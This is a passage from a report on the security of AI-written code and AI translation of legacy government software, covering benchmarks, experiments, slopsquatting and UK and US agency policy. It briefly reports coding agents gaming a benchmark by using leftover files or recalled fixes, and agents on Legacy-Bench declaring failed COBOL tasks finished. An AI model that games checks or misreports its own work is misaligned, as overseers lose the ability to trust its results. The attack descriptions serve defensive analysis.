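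The rows are not strictly comparable. Endor Labs excludes tasks whose security tests it considers too strict, and it has changed its scoring as it discovered how agents cheat. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that some agents had found the answer in leftover files and others had recalled the published fix from training. Removing recalled answers lowered Claude Opus 5's score for code that both works and is secure from 46.4% to 32.4%. Fable 5.1 lost only 3.9 points, so it leads on the adjusted score but not on the raw one.

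Memorized code can also lower a model's score. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability. Memorization would neither help nor hurt much on a new program for one agency, because no model has been trained on that program's code.

Veracode's flat results are compatible with the rising scores on SusVibes because Veracode tests bare models on short tasks, while SusVibes tests agents that can explore a project and run its tests. Agencies that buy coding tools today mostly buy agents, so the rising scores are more relevant to them. But the best agent on SusVibes still writes vulnerable code more often than safe code.

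### Asking for secure code

If models leave out defences they know about, a reminder should help. Five sets of researchers have tested this, with very different results.

| Source | Added instruction | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | One sentence asking for secure code | Working and secure | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4-Pro | The same sentence | Working and secure | 18.0% | 19.1% |
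| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Sonnet 5.5 | A general request for security | Working and secure | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | The exact weakness class to avoid | Working and secure | 11.8% | 15.1% |
| Blain and Noiseux, five models | Security best practices | Programs with a flaw | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| Andročec, two agents | A paragraph of security requirements | Scanner findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |

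Reminders to write secure code seem to work best when a strong recent model faces a problem with a standard solution. With a one-sentence reminder, three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested produced working and secure code in about half of the tasks on memory safety, file paths and unsafe loading of data. The success rate on tasks about exposing information stayed close to zero, because a general reminder doesn't specify which records are confidential. The small gain that Zhao and colleagues measured from naming the weakness also understates the value of reminders, since their agents had already received a general one.

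Reminding a model to write secure code can also make its programs less likely to work. With a reminder, Sonnet 5.5 passed more security tests, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%, which cancelled most of the gain.

Andročec's experiment is probably the largest such test of complete applications. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as using safe database queries, hashing passwords and letting users act only on their own data. Scanners and automated probes examined all 400 applications in the same way.

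The paragraph cut the number of findings by about a third with both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Much of the overall reduction, however, was in settings that a scanner can easily check, such as security headers (instructions that a website sends to the browser). Andročec set aside 832 of the 7,553 findings as likely false alarms and did not confirm that any of the remaining 6,721 was exploitable. The experiment therefore supports adding the paragraph, but it doesn't show that the applications became a third harder to break into.

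The same paragraph doubled the number of outside packages that the applications used, from about three to more than six. A package is ready-made code that a program downloads and relies on. Some additions served no purpose, such as the login software that the agents often installed for applications that had no users. Warnings about serious known vulnerabilities in packages rose from 198 to 344, and three packages accounted for all the warnings that came only from the new additions. Twelve applications that met the same requirements with different packages had no such warnings. That comparison is small, and the agents rather than the researcher chose the packages, but it suggests naming approved packages in the prompt.

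### Repairing code with AI

Developers can also have a model review and correct its own work. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 prompts, ten times for each of two repair methods. When the models received an AI reviewer's comments, scanner findings fell by 42%, from an average of 1.34 per program to 0.78. When the models also received the scanners' findings, the drop was 57%. The second figure overstates the improvement, because the same scanners were used to guide the corrections and to measure the result.

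Between 15% and 22% of the repairs, depending on the model and method, introduced a type of finding that the code did not have before. With the better method, the models added 278 new findings in 1,040 repairs, nearly half of all the findings that remained at the end. Surikov tested one round of repair. If later rounds went the same way, the number of findings would level off above zero, and a team that repeated the repairs until the scan was clean might only have arrived at code that the scanner can't analyze.

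Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues saw the same side effect with five models and four programming languages. Every method they tried could eliminate SQL injection, which has a standard fix, but input checks were much harder to get right. Code that a model added to clean up user input often contained a new mistake.

One model may succeed at a task where another fails. Wu and colleagues tested six models, and for 44% of the tasks at least one of them produced a working and secure answer, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. But someone would still have to identify which of the six answers was secure, and all six models failed on the other 56% of the tasks.

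### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes write code that uses a package nobody has published. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains how attackers can exploit this by querying popular models at scale, noting which package names they invent most often, and registering those names on a public registry with malicious code inside. A developer or agent that follows the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's package. This attack is called slopsquatting, a name that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

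The trick is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register misspelled names and wait for someone to mistype. A popular model can give the same wrong name to thousands of people, whereas a typing mistake affects only one. The malicious code may run on the developer's machine, with access to any passwords and source code there, so the damage can begin before an agency's new website goes live.

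*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier measurement on 2026's leading models. The models now differ less from one another, but they still invent package names. Agencies that keep confidential code on their own machines may depend on smaller models. Raj and Sahu (2026) tested such models with 300 prompts in *Names Can Hurt*. Their system produced code free of suspect packages in 76% of runs. Half of the names it flagged existed on PyPI, the main registry for Python, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

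Checking that a package exists before installing it would therefore have missed half of these cases, and it would also fail against an attacker who had already registered the name. Someone still has to check that each package is the right one, and a security prompt like Andročec's roughly doubles the number of packages to check. These studies measure how often models create an opening for attackers, but they don't measure how often attackers have used one.

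## Comparisons of AI-written with human-written code

Studies comparing the security of AI-written and human-written code have found results that vary by language and model. In the largest study, AI models wrote more functions with suspected security flaws than people did in Python and Java. In C the rates were similar, and the human-written code had more of the most serious suspected flaws. That study used old models, but a smaller test of a model released in May 2026 also found a gap, mainly in Python.

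### Experiments with programmers

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security tasks. They randomly assigned 33 of them to have access to an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
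|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 12 of the 33 people with the AI assistant wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without it. The assistant often joined the user's input directly to the database command, and people copied that code.

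The control group had only 14 participants, and the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary implies. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience and the number of comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant on any single task. For all the tasks together, a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time even if the assistant had no effect.

The experiment also found overconfidence among people who had the assistant. On every task, they rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant least did best. On the folder task, people with secure answers rated their trust in it at an average of 1.5 out of 5, while people with insecure answers averaged 4. Inexperience, rather than trust, may have caused the mistakes, because inexperienced programmers may trust an assistant more and also know less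 about security. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's suggestions, and those with such experience copied 7%.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect. They asked students to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and could analyse the code of 58 students. Those who received suggestions from a Codex model introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those who did not. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. But 105 students had signed up, so the two groups may have differed by the end despite random assignment.

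The two results conflict less than they seem to, since Perry and colleagues also saw no clear effect on their one task in C. Their other tasks depended mostly on knowing a safe method, such as which kind of encryption to choose. An assistant could supply an answer that worked, leaving the programmer little reason to look for a safer one. The shopping list task depended on handling memory carefully throughout the program.

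The working conditions also differed. Perry and colleagues' participants had two hours and asked for code in a separate window, whereas the students in the other experiment had two weeks, a set of tests and suggestions that appeared as they typed. With so many differences, nobody can tell which one mattered most. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because Codex was so weak that it sometimes returned JavaScript when asked for C.

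A newer trial, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), tested 44 professional Java developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a person's Gmail account with their permission. The developers knew the researchers would judge the security of their code.

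Nobody wrote a fully secure program, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, none of the 44 developers checked that the server's certificate matched its name, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. Copilot made no significant difference to security, but it helped developers get their code to work. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot finished a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and their average time was 23 minutes instead of 62.

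Overconfidence was common in both groups. Only four of the 44 developers recognised that their connection code was insecure, and only seven recognised this about their code for the Gmail task. Fewer of them used Copilot, but that difference could be due to chance. This suggests that overconfidence is partly a general habit of programmers rather than an effect of AI.

Because everyone failed, the trial had little chance of detecting whether Copilot made security worse. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. None of the three experiments gave programmers an AI agent, which many developers now use.

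### Matched samples of human and AI code

Another comparison has models write their own versions of code that people have already written. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, did this with 787,562 functions (small named blocks of code) from about 34,000 public projects. They gave three models each function's written description and its opening line, which names its inputs. Each model then wrote the function, and the scanner Semgrep checked the human version and the three model versions for patterns that suggest a vulnerability.

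| Language | Functions | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 285,249 | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 221,795 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 280,518 | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Each percentage is the share of functions with at least one security finding. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20B for C.

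The rate of findings varied as much among models as between models and people. In Python, Qwen's rate was almost the same as the human rate. In Java, DeepSeek's was more than six times the human rate, although 62% of its findings were for writing sensitive information to log files or leaving debugging code in place. These are real weaknesses, but they are usually easier to remove than a design mistake. Qwen's low rate in C is partly due to the 16% of its C functions that were empty or too badly formed for the scanner to read.

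When only high-severity findings were counted, the gap widened in Java and reversed in C. The models' Java code had between 1.6 and 10.9 times as many high-severity findings as the human code. In C, the human code had 13,565 such findings and the models' code had between 5,941 and 11,491. Half of the findings in human C code were possible buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The models' code had fewer of these, but all three models produced more race conditions, in which an attacker can change something after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

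In Python, the extra findings in the models' code were concentrated in a few weakness classes. GPT-3.5's code had 13,419 findings for operating system command injection, in which user input can become part of a command to the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human code.

Matching the functions rules out the possibility that these gaps arose because people and models were doing different jobs, but the comparison still isn't completely fair. The human functions had already been published, many of them in popular projects where others may have corrected them, while the models' versions were first drafts. The models also saw only a description, not the surrounding project. A human function without an input check may be safe because another part of its project checks the input.

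Improta and colleagues did not run the code either, so they could not determine how many of the AI functions worked as described or how many of the findings an attacker could exploit.

To see whether a stronger model would do better, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions. The scanner flagged 30.2% of Claude's versions and 22.7% of the human-written ones.

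| Language | Claude Opus 4.8 | Human | Was the gap significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 28.0% | 15.5% | Yes |
| Java | 16.0% | 12.5% | No |
| C | 46.5% | 40.0% | Borderline |

High-severity findings were clearly more common in Claude's code than in the human code only in Python, at 7.5% compared with 1.5%. These tasks came from a set on which at least two of the older models had made the same type of mistake, which favours the human code, much as benchmarks built from known human vulnerabilities favour the AI. The gap may therefore be smaller on ordinary tasks, but the result makes it unlikely that only the older models had the problem.

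### Flaws per line, per feature and in total

In the matched C samples, the gpt-oss code had 17% fewer findings than the human code but about 50% more per line (11.8 per 1,000 lines compared with 7.8), because its functions were shorter, averaging 14.5 lines compared with 26.4.

If the shorter function does the same job, the count per function is fairer. Improta and colleagues suspect that it often doesn't, and that the models' functions were short partly because they left out input checks and the handling of errors and unusual cases. Someone would have to add these later, which could introduce new flaws.

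A third measure is the total number of flaws, which also depends on how much software a team produces. In the invented example below, a team writes ten features a year by hand and thirty with AI.

| Way of working | Features | Lines per feature | Flaws per 1,000 lines | Flaws per feature | Total flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| AI, same rate per line | 30 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 |
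| AI, short code | 30 | 500 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 24 |
| AI, long code | 30 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 36 |

In the second row, the AI's code has the same rate of flaws as the team's, and the total still triples. In the third, AI-written features have fewer flaws than handwritten ones, despite having more flaws per line. In the last, the AI's code has fewer flaws per line, yet the team ends up with the highest total. Keeping the total at ten while delivering thirty features would require two-thirds fewer flaws per feature.

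The right measure of flaws depends on the decision. An agency that needs only ten particular features should compare flaws per feature, but one that expects AI to triple its output should look at the total number of flaws, because each additional service gives attackers something else to probe. Flaws per line are useful mainly for comparing pieces of code that do similar work at similar length.

Limited review capacity makes the effect of volume larger. Suppose the team can review 10,000 lines a year and catches half the flaws in what it reviews. When it writes code by hand, it reviews everything and releases five flaws. When it uses AI, with the same number of flaws per line, it reviews a third of the code, catches five flaws and releases 25. The number of flaws that reach users rises fivefold, while output triples.

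In the Java trial, every program that developers completed was insecure, with or without Copilot. But on the Gmail task, Copilot users finished 20 working programs and the others finished 10, so Copilot users produced twice as many insecure programs that could go live.

### AI-written code in public projects

Researchers examine public projects to learn what happens after developers edit, review and release AI-generated code, because experiments can't show this. They first have to work out which code an AI wrote.

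One way to find AI-written code is to search for code that developers have labelled as such. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "with GitHub Copilot". They removed duplicates and documents, and kept 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. A scanner found at least one weakness in 861 (12.1%) of the 7,117 files they could analyse. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python and about 9% for JavaScript.

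Schreiber and Tippe's study has no human baseline, and its rate per file can't be compared with Improta and colleagues' rates per function. Its sample is also unusual. More than nine in ten of the files were credited to ChatGPT, and Schreiber and Tippe acknowledge that people who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be students or beginners.

The labels marking code as AI-generated are also uncertain. Schreiber and Tippe had to discard 280 files because the word "from" was part of an ordinary import statement. In the remaining files, they counted everything after the comment as AI-generated, but the first security-related finding typically came 43 lines later, and a person may have written that code. Their ranking of the tools is doubtful too. They report that Copilot's Python had far more lines per flaw than ChatGPT's, but dividing their own totals gives 163 lines per flaw for Copilot and 229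 for ChatGPT.

The other approach is to infer from the code's style whether AI wrote it. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined five existing detectors of AI-written text and applied them to changes in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from January 2022 to mid-2025. The share of files they flagged as AI-generated ranged from 25% in Java to 45% in TypeScript. They conclude that AI writes mostly routine code, such as documentation, tests and the code that connects components, while people keep control of the core logic. Their figures only partly support this, since the detector flagged 39% of documentation files but also 34% of core logic and only 22% of tests.

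A larger problem is the detector's error rate. In a test on equal numbers of human and AI files, it recognised 72% of the AI files, and 72% of the files it flagged were AI-generated. It therefore must also have flagged about 29% of the human files.

Suppose AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 files in a project. At those rates, the detector would flag 72 of them and about 258 of the 900 human-written files. It would put the AI-written share at 33% instead of 10%, and humans would have written nearly four in five of the flagged files. Any difference in security between flagged and unflagged files would mostly be a difference between two groups of human programmers.

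Some of the results look like errors of this kind. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although Copilot became generally available only in June of that year and ChatGPT near the end of it. The human-written files in their test dated from 2008 to 2010, before TypeScript existed, so the test couldn't measure how often the detector mistakes ordinary modern TypeScript for AI output.

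### CVE records traced to AI-written code

Wang and colleagues also applied the detector to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records, to estimate how many disclosed vulnerabilities AI had introduced. They attributed more than 75% to people. The rest, under 25%, is a smaller share than the detector would be expected to flag by mistake if people had written all the code. The count therefore can't show how many vulnerabilities came from AI-generated code, though some recent ones surely did.

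Wang and colleagues found that AI's share was unusually high in a few weakness classes, including mistakes in preparing data for spreadsheet export (51%) and weak protection of stored passwords (43%). Both figures are plausible, because these weaknesses involve short, standard pieces of code that a model may have learned in an outdated form. They also report nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, which they attribute to developers using the same models. But a detector that looks for regular, predictable code may flag standard snippets regardless of who wrote them, and people have long copied the same examples from websites.

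The median severity score was almost the same for flaws attributed to AI (7.0 out of 10) and to people (7.1). Attackers could reach 87% of the AI-attributed flaws over a network, compared with 81% of the others. Wrong attributions tend to hide real differences, so the similar severity scores are weak evidence that AI's flaws are no more severe.

Even with better labels, researchers could not always tell whether a person or an AI wrote faulty code. CVE records don't include this information, so researchers usually look up who added the lines that the fix changed. They could blame an AI agent for a person's mistake if the agent had only moved or reformatted an old function, and they would attribute a chatbot's code to the developer who pasted it in. If the flaw is a missing permission check, as on the benefits site, there is no faulty line to look up.

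The CVE records that name an AI system don't help compare AI-written with human-written code either, because they list the system as the finder of the flaw, not as the author of the flawed code.

### Whether checking can close the gap

The case against AI-generated code is strongest for Python and for teams that use AI to produce much more software. In Python, code from both old and new models has had more findings than human-written code, and at any given rate, more code produces more findings. Developers may not make up for this by checking. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) cites an industry report which found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code but fewer than half consistently check it. In the Java trial, only two of the 44 developers deliberately brought up security with Copilot, even though they knew it would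 count.

The case for AI-written code starts with the poor security of human-written code. The professionals in that trial wrote no secure programs on their own either, and human-written C code had more high-severity findings than C code from any of the models. Most comparisons also judge a first draft, and AI makes it practical to run further checks on every change.

There is some evidence that asking an AI assistant to improve the security of its code works. When Mousavi and colleagues returned to the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard. But it corrected only 42% of the missing checks on the server's name, and on the Gmail task it never mentioned three protections that every program lacked.

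Surikov's tests of AI repair used newer models. Before repair, 31% to 54% of the programs had no scanner findings, depending on the model. After a round of repair that used both an AI reviewer and the scanners' results, the share rose to 65% to 75%. The model with the best first drafts, Opus 4.8, did not have the best final results, so comparing first drafts may favour the wrong tool. The final shares are probably too high, because the scanners used to measure the results also guided the repairs.

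Repair on that scale would more than offset the gap in scanner findings that Improta and colleagues measured for Opus 4.8. AI-generated code still might not be safer than human code, because people can use the same scanners and AI reviewers on code they write by hand. None of these studies put both kinds of code through the same checks and counted the flaws that remained.

Gəruslu and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of AI-generated code and found reports of both improvements and risks. Quality depended partly on how developers worded their requests, how precisely they specified the task and how much expertise they had. A developer who doesn't know that a page needs a permission check will probably omit the check when writing the code by hand, and is unlikely to notice when a model omits it.

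## Using AI to write and rewrite government software

Governments now use AI to write new software, and some hope to use it to translate their oldest programs into modern languages. They have published figures on the time AI saves, but none on whether the resulting software is harder to attack.

### Coding assistants in government

From November 2024 to February 2025, the UK's Government Digital Service let government developers try GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist. It made 2,500 licences available, according to its *AI coding assistant trial* (2025). Developers redeemed more than 1,250 of them, and over 1,000 people in 50 departments used the tools, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*.

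Developers estimated that AI saved them an average of 56 minutes per working day, or about 28 working days a year. 65% said they finished tasks faster, and 58% said they would rather not go back to working without AI. According to Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025), the trial measured usage, the share of suggestions that developers accepted, productivity, time saved and satisfaction, but not security.

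Developers used only 15% of the generated code without editing it, which the government presents as a sign that they were checking it carefully. The figure has some bearing on security, but developers also change code because it doesn't work or doesn't suit the rest of the project, and the figure doesn't separate code they corrected from code they threw away. A developer can also rewrite most of a suggestion and still leave out a permission check.

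Use of AI coding tools has grown since the trial. The Government Digital Service offered public bodies licences of up to six months for several tools, including Copilot, Gemini and Claude (*Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government*, 2026). The environment department, Defra (2026), reports that its developers' chat and agent interactions rose from 780 a month to more than 10,000. According to the Home Office's *Use AI tools*, most of its engineers use Copilot, and some are trying out agents that write code on their own from a specification.

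American agencies have published less. The Pentagon wants AI coding tools for "tens of thousands" of military and civilian developers, who had no standard access to them in February 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users*). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that military developers already use AI assistants to modernise decades-old code. Bloomberg Government's *AI Coder ‘Devin’ Aims to Modernize Government Systems* names the Army, the Navy and the Treasury as customers of Cognition, whose coding agent Devin is authorised for federal use.

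### Rules for reviewing AI-generated code

The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance, last updated in December 2025, makes programmers solely responsible for code they produce with an AI assistant. They should commit only changes they understand, and at least one other person must review each change before it is merged into the main version of the program. The guidance treats giving a development tool direct access to a live system as an unacceptable risk. It also warns that models can invent version numbers for outside packages, which attackers can exploit in the same way as invented package names.

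The guidance is too reassuring when it describes the output of coding assistants as easy to test and therefore easier to safeguard than ordinary AI-written text. It is easy to test whether code works, but more than half of the best agent's working solutions on the SusVibes benchmark were vulnerable.

The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard from March 2026, holds AI-assisted code to the same security requirements as human-written code. It also requires teams to mark AI-assisted changes, for instance with a tag in the note that accompanies each change. Researchers who study public projects have had to guess which code an AI wrote, but if Home Office teams apply the tags consistently, the department could eventually compare the flaws that remain after review in AI-assisted code and in other code.

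The Ministry of Justice's draft *AI Coding Assistant Strategy* (June 2026) describes the ministry's use of these tools as "active but uncoordinated". Teams had chosen tools independently, and the ministry had not confirmed a secure configuration for any of the tools it was approving. It also did not know how many times the tools had exposed data. It rated the risk that AI-generated code would introduce vulnerabilities as high in both likelihood and impact. The ministry plans to consider security when it evaluates tools, but none of the strategy's five success metrics counts vulnerabilities.

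### How to translate an old program

If an agency wants to move its 45-year-old benefits program from COBOL to Java, it first has to work out what the program does. An AI model can read the COBOL and describe its rules in plain language for staff to check. Checking is often hard because the code may be the only complete record of the rules, and it doesn't show which of its behaviours anyone intended.

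Say the program pays a claimant for three days at a weekly rate of £92.25. The exact amount is £39.5357. COBOL drops the digits that don't fit in the result unless the programmer asked for rounding, so the old program pays £39.53.

The model then writes the Java version. If it rounds in the usual way, the claimant receives £39.54. The one-penny difference is trivial on its own, but the department's totals will no longer match those in other systems.

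Next, the team runs both programs on the same past claims, as it would after a repair, and the extra penny shows up immediately. However, this test finds differences only in the cases someone thinks to run, and honest claims contain no attacks. Two programs can produce the same results on ten million past claims but behave differently when someone enters a name 5,000 characters long.

Finally, the agency switches to the new system. It usually runs the two systems side by side at first, moves users and data across in stages, and keeps the old system in case something goes wrong. Until it switches the old system off, it has to protect both systems, as well as the software that connects them and a second copy of the claimants' data.

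### What happens to the flaws

A comparison test treats every difference as an error, including security improvements. If the old software gives any letter to anyone who asks for it by number, a faithful translation does the same, and a version that blocks such requests fails the test. The team therefore needs a separate security review to decide what the new program should do differently.

A translation can also introduce a flaw even if every line is correct. On a mainframe, separate security software often controls who may run a program or open a file, so the program doesn't check this itself. If an agency moves only the program and puts it behind a website, the new system will lack that check.

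| Old program | Faithful translation into a memory-safe language | Effect on the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| An overlong input overwrites nearby memory | The language blocks the write, though the program may crash | Removed |
| Any user can open any letter by its number | Any user still can | Carried across |
| User input becomes part of a database command | It still does | Carried across |
| The mainframe decides who may run the program | Nothing on the new server does | Introduced |
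| The program uses almost no outside packages | The program uses several, some of them vulnerable | Introduced |

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives a small example of a security flaw removed by translating a program from C to Rust. The C program, which handles logins, reserves eight bytes for the password the user types. A longer input spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the variable that records whether the login succeeded, so an attacker can get in without the password. When Wallach asked Google's Gemini to translate the program into Rust, the new version could hold a password of any length, and the attack no longer worked.

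But the Rust version still has the correct password written in its code, where anyone who obtains a copy can read it. Rust can prevent the overflow because the rule against writing outside reserved memory is the same for every program. Rules about who may log in or see a particular letter differ between agencies, and a programming language can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down. Wallach also notes that injection attacks remain possible in safe languages.

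About 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical software such as Chrome and Windows involve memory errors, according to Wallach. The share is probably much lower in a COBOL benefits system, because COBOL programs seldom manage memory the way C programs do. Moving such a system to Java may still make it easier to maintain, patch and connect to modern login methods, but it would probably gain less from memory safety than an old C program would.

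### TRACTOR and the translation of C into Rust

DARPA's main attempt to automate the rewriting of old code is TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). When it announced the programme, DARPA (2024) said that the Defense Department has many long-lived systems that depend on languages like C. Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line.

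Six teams started work in June 2025 under DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* program, with approaches that range from machine learning to traditional program analysis. Their translations must match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's code, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, from four universities, received $5 million.

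DARPA cares about style because a program can be written in Rust without being safe. Wallach shows an older tool, c2rust, turning a C program of a few lines, which greets the user by name, into more than 30 lines of Rust. Much of the Rust is marked "unsafe", which lets code do things that Rust's compiler would otherwise reject. Like the original, the new program crashes if the user gives no name. According to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), Rust's protection depends on having no unsafe code in the program or in any package it uses. An agency that pays for a translation should therefore ask how much of it is unsafe code.

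By early 2026, the TRACTOR teams had been tested only on small C programs that the evaluators wrote for the purpose, and Wallach thought it was too early to say which approach was winning. Other researchers have worked on real software, but according to Lbath and colleagues, the largest C programs that language models have translated into safe Rust contain only a few thousand lines. Large government systems can contain millions of lines.

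Size matters because Rust strictly limits which parts of a program may use and change a piece of data. C programs often share data in ways that break these rules, so a translator has to redesign the data and every part of the program that touches it. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in interpreters (programs that run other programs' code) and built an AI system called Reboot to translate them. They note that translating one function at a time makes testing harder, because a translated function can't simply run as part of the original program.

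Wallach expects that proving the two versions behave alike will be harder than the translation itself. Old programs often lack good tests, and if the code is the only specification, it is unclear what "equivalent" should mean. Without strong evidence of equivalence, the people responsible for a working C program have little reason to replace it.

### How well models handle COBOL

AI models are fairly good at explaining what COBOL programs do. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026), a benchmark from Kalmantic Labs, tests models by having them document COBOL programs, then checks their statements about each program's behaviour by running the program. Five AI systems scored between 86% and 92% across 200 programs. The score combines several qualities of the documentation, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the statements were true.

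Models from early 2026 did far worse when they had to produce working code. On Factory's *Legacy-Bench*, a test of agents on old programming languages, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.1% in COBOL. The agents compiled and ran their code, looked at the output and reported that they had finished. In 97% of the failures, the agent treated the task as solved. Factory sells coding agents, but this result reflects poorly on them. A government agency can't rely on an agent's own report that a translation is correct. An agent that misinterprets a benefits rule may also repeat the mistake in the tests it writes.

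*OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models made substantial gains in COBOL and Fortran on the company's own benchmarks. Smith considers the real test to be whether migrated code preserves business rules, exact arithmetic and behaviour in live use. On Vals AI's *Code Migration* benchmark, in which models rebuild working programs in another language, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score in late October 2026, at 69.8%. The next two models scored about two points lower, so the remaining failures are not limited to one developer's model.

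These benchmarks measure whether the new code or documentation is correct. None counts vulnerabilities before and after translation, and no government has published such a count for a system it has translated with AI.

### The plan to move Social Security off COBOL

The best-known plan for a large conversion concerns the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays benefits to about 75 million people. Its COBOL programs issue Social Security numbers, manage payments and calculate benefits. The agency has wanted to replace COBOL for years. Federal News Network described an earlier plan to move to a language such as Java. In that article, an official called COBOL stable but said the agency struggled to manage periodic changes at its size.

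*DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, a Wired article republished by Reader Supported News, reported in March 2025 that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was planning to rebuild the Social Security Administration's code within months. It warned that even minor changes could set off failures across several benefit programmes. By April the plan was a three-year, $1 billion upgrade with AI assistance, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles*. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025), which drew on dozens of insiders, found that DOGE had ignored upgrades the agency urgently needed.

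The Social Security Administration now makes more modest promises. Its *Agency Strategic Plan FYs 2026–2030* (2026) attributes some of the agency's poor service to "aging legacy systems" and commits to modernising technology "where possible". The plan's strategic goals don't mention COBOL. The agency has not published results from any AI translation of its core programs, so the case provides evidence about how such plans change but not about security.

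A long migration can leave old systems without recommended changes. GAO has made many recommendations to the Social Security Administration that require changes to its IT. According to the agency's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*, it will make those changes in its new systems instead of the old ones. This avoids doing the work twice, but the old systems will go without the changes until the modernisation is finished. If an agency treats security fixes the same way, a three-year delay in its migration means three more years of exposure.

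### Who answers for the code

The British rules clearly assign responsibility for ordinary changes to the programmer who commits the code, and the Home Office standard extends it to the whole team. The team must also understand what it runs well enough to vouch for its security. This is reasonable for a change of 40 lines but much harder for a translated system. If the system has a million lines, and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour for five hours a day, the review would take one person about 670 working days, or roughly three years.

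An agency in a hurry will review only a sample of the translated code, and an official will have to approve a program that nobody has read in full. Perhaps nobody had read all of the old program either, but decades of use had revealed many of its mistakes, and staff had learned to work around others. The translation starts without that history, and an investigator may be unable to trace a wrong payment or a data leak to a decision that any person made.

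Naming a responsible programmer doesn't give that person the understanding that the rules require. The UK guidance recommends small, specific changes so that reviewers can keep up. An agency translating a system could follow this advice by replacing one part at a time, though it would lose some of the speed that made AI attractive. If a contractor does the work, the contract also has to settle who will fix a flaw found five years later, and whether that person will be able to understand the code.

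### What coding agents can reach

A coding assistant needs to read a project to be useful, and it often reads more than its users realise. Defra's *Security* warns that assistants index the whole project folder, including files that may contain passwords and keys. The UK guidance adds that the tool may upload these secrets to the company that runs the model. An agent that can also run commands and submit changes has much of a developer's access.

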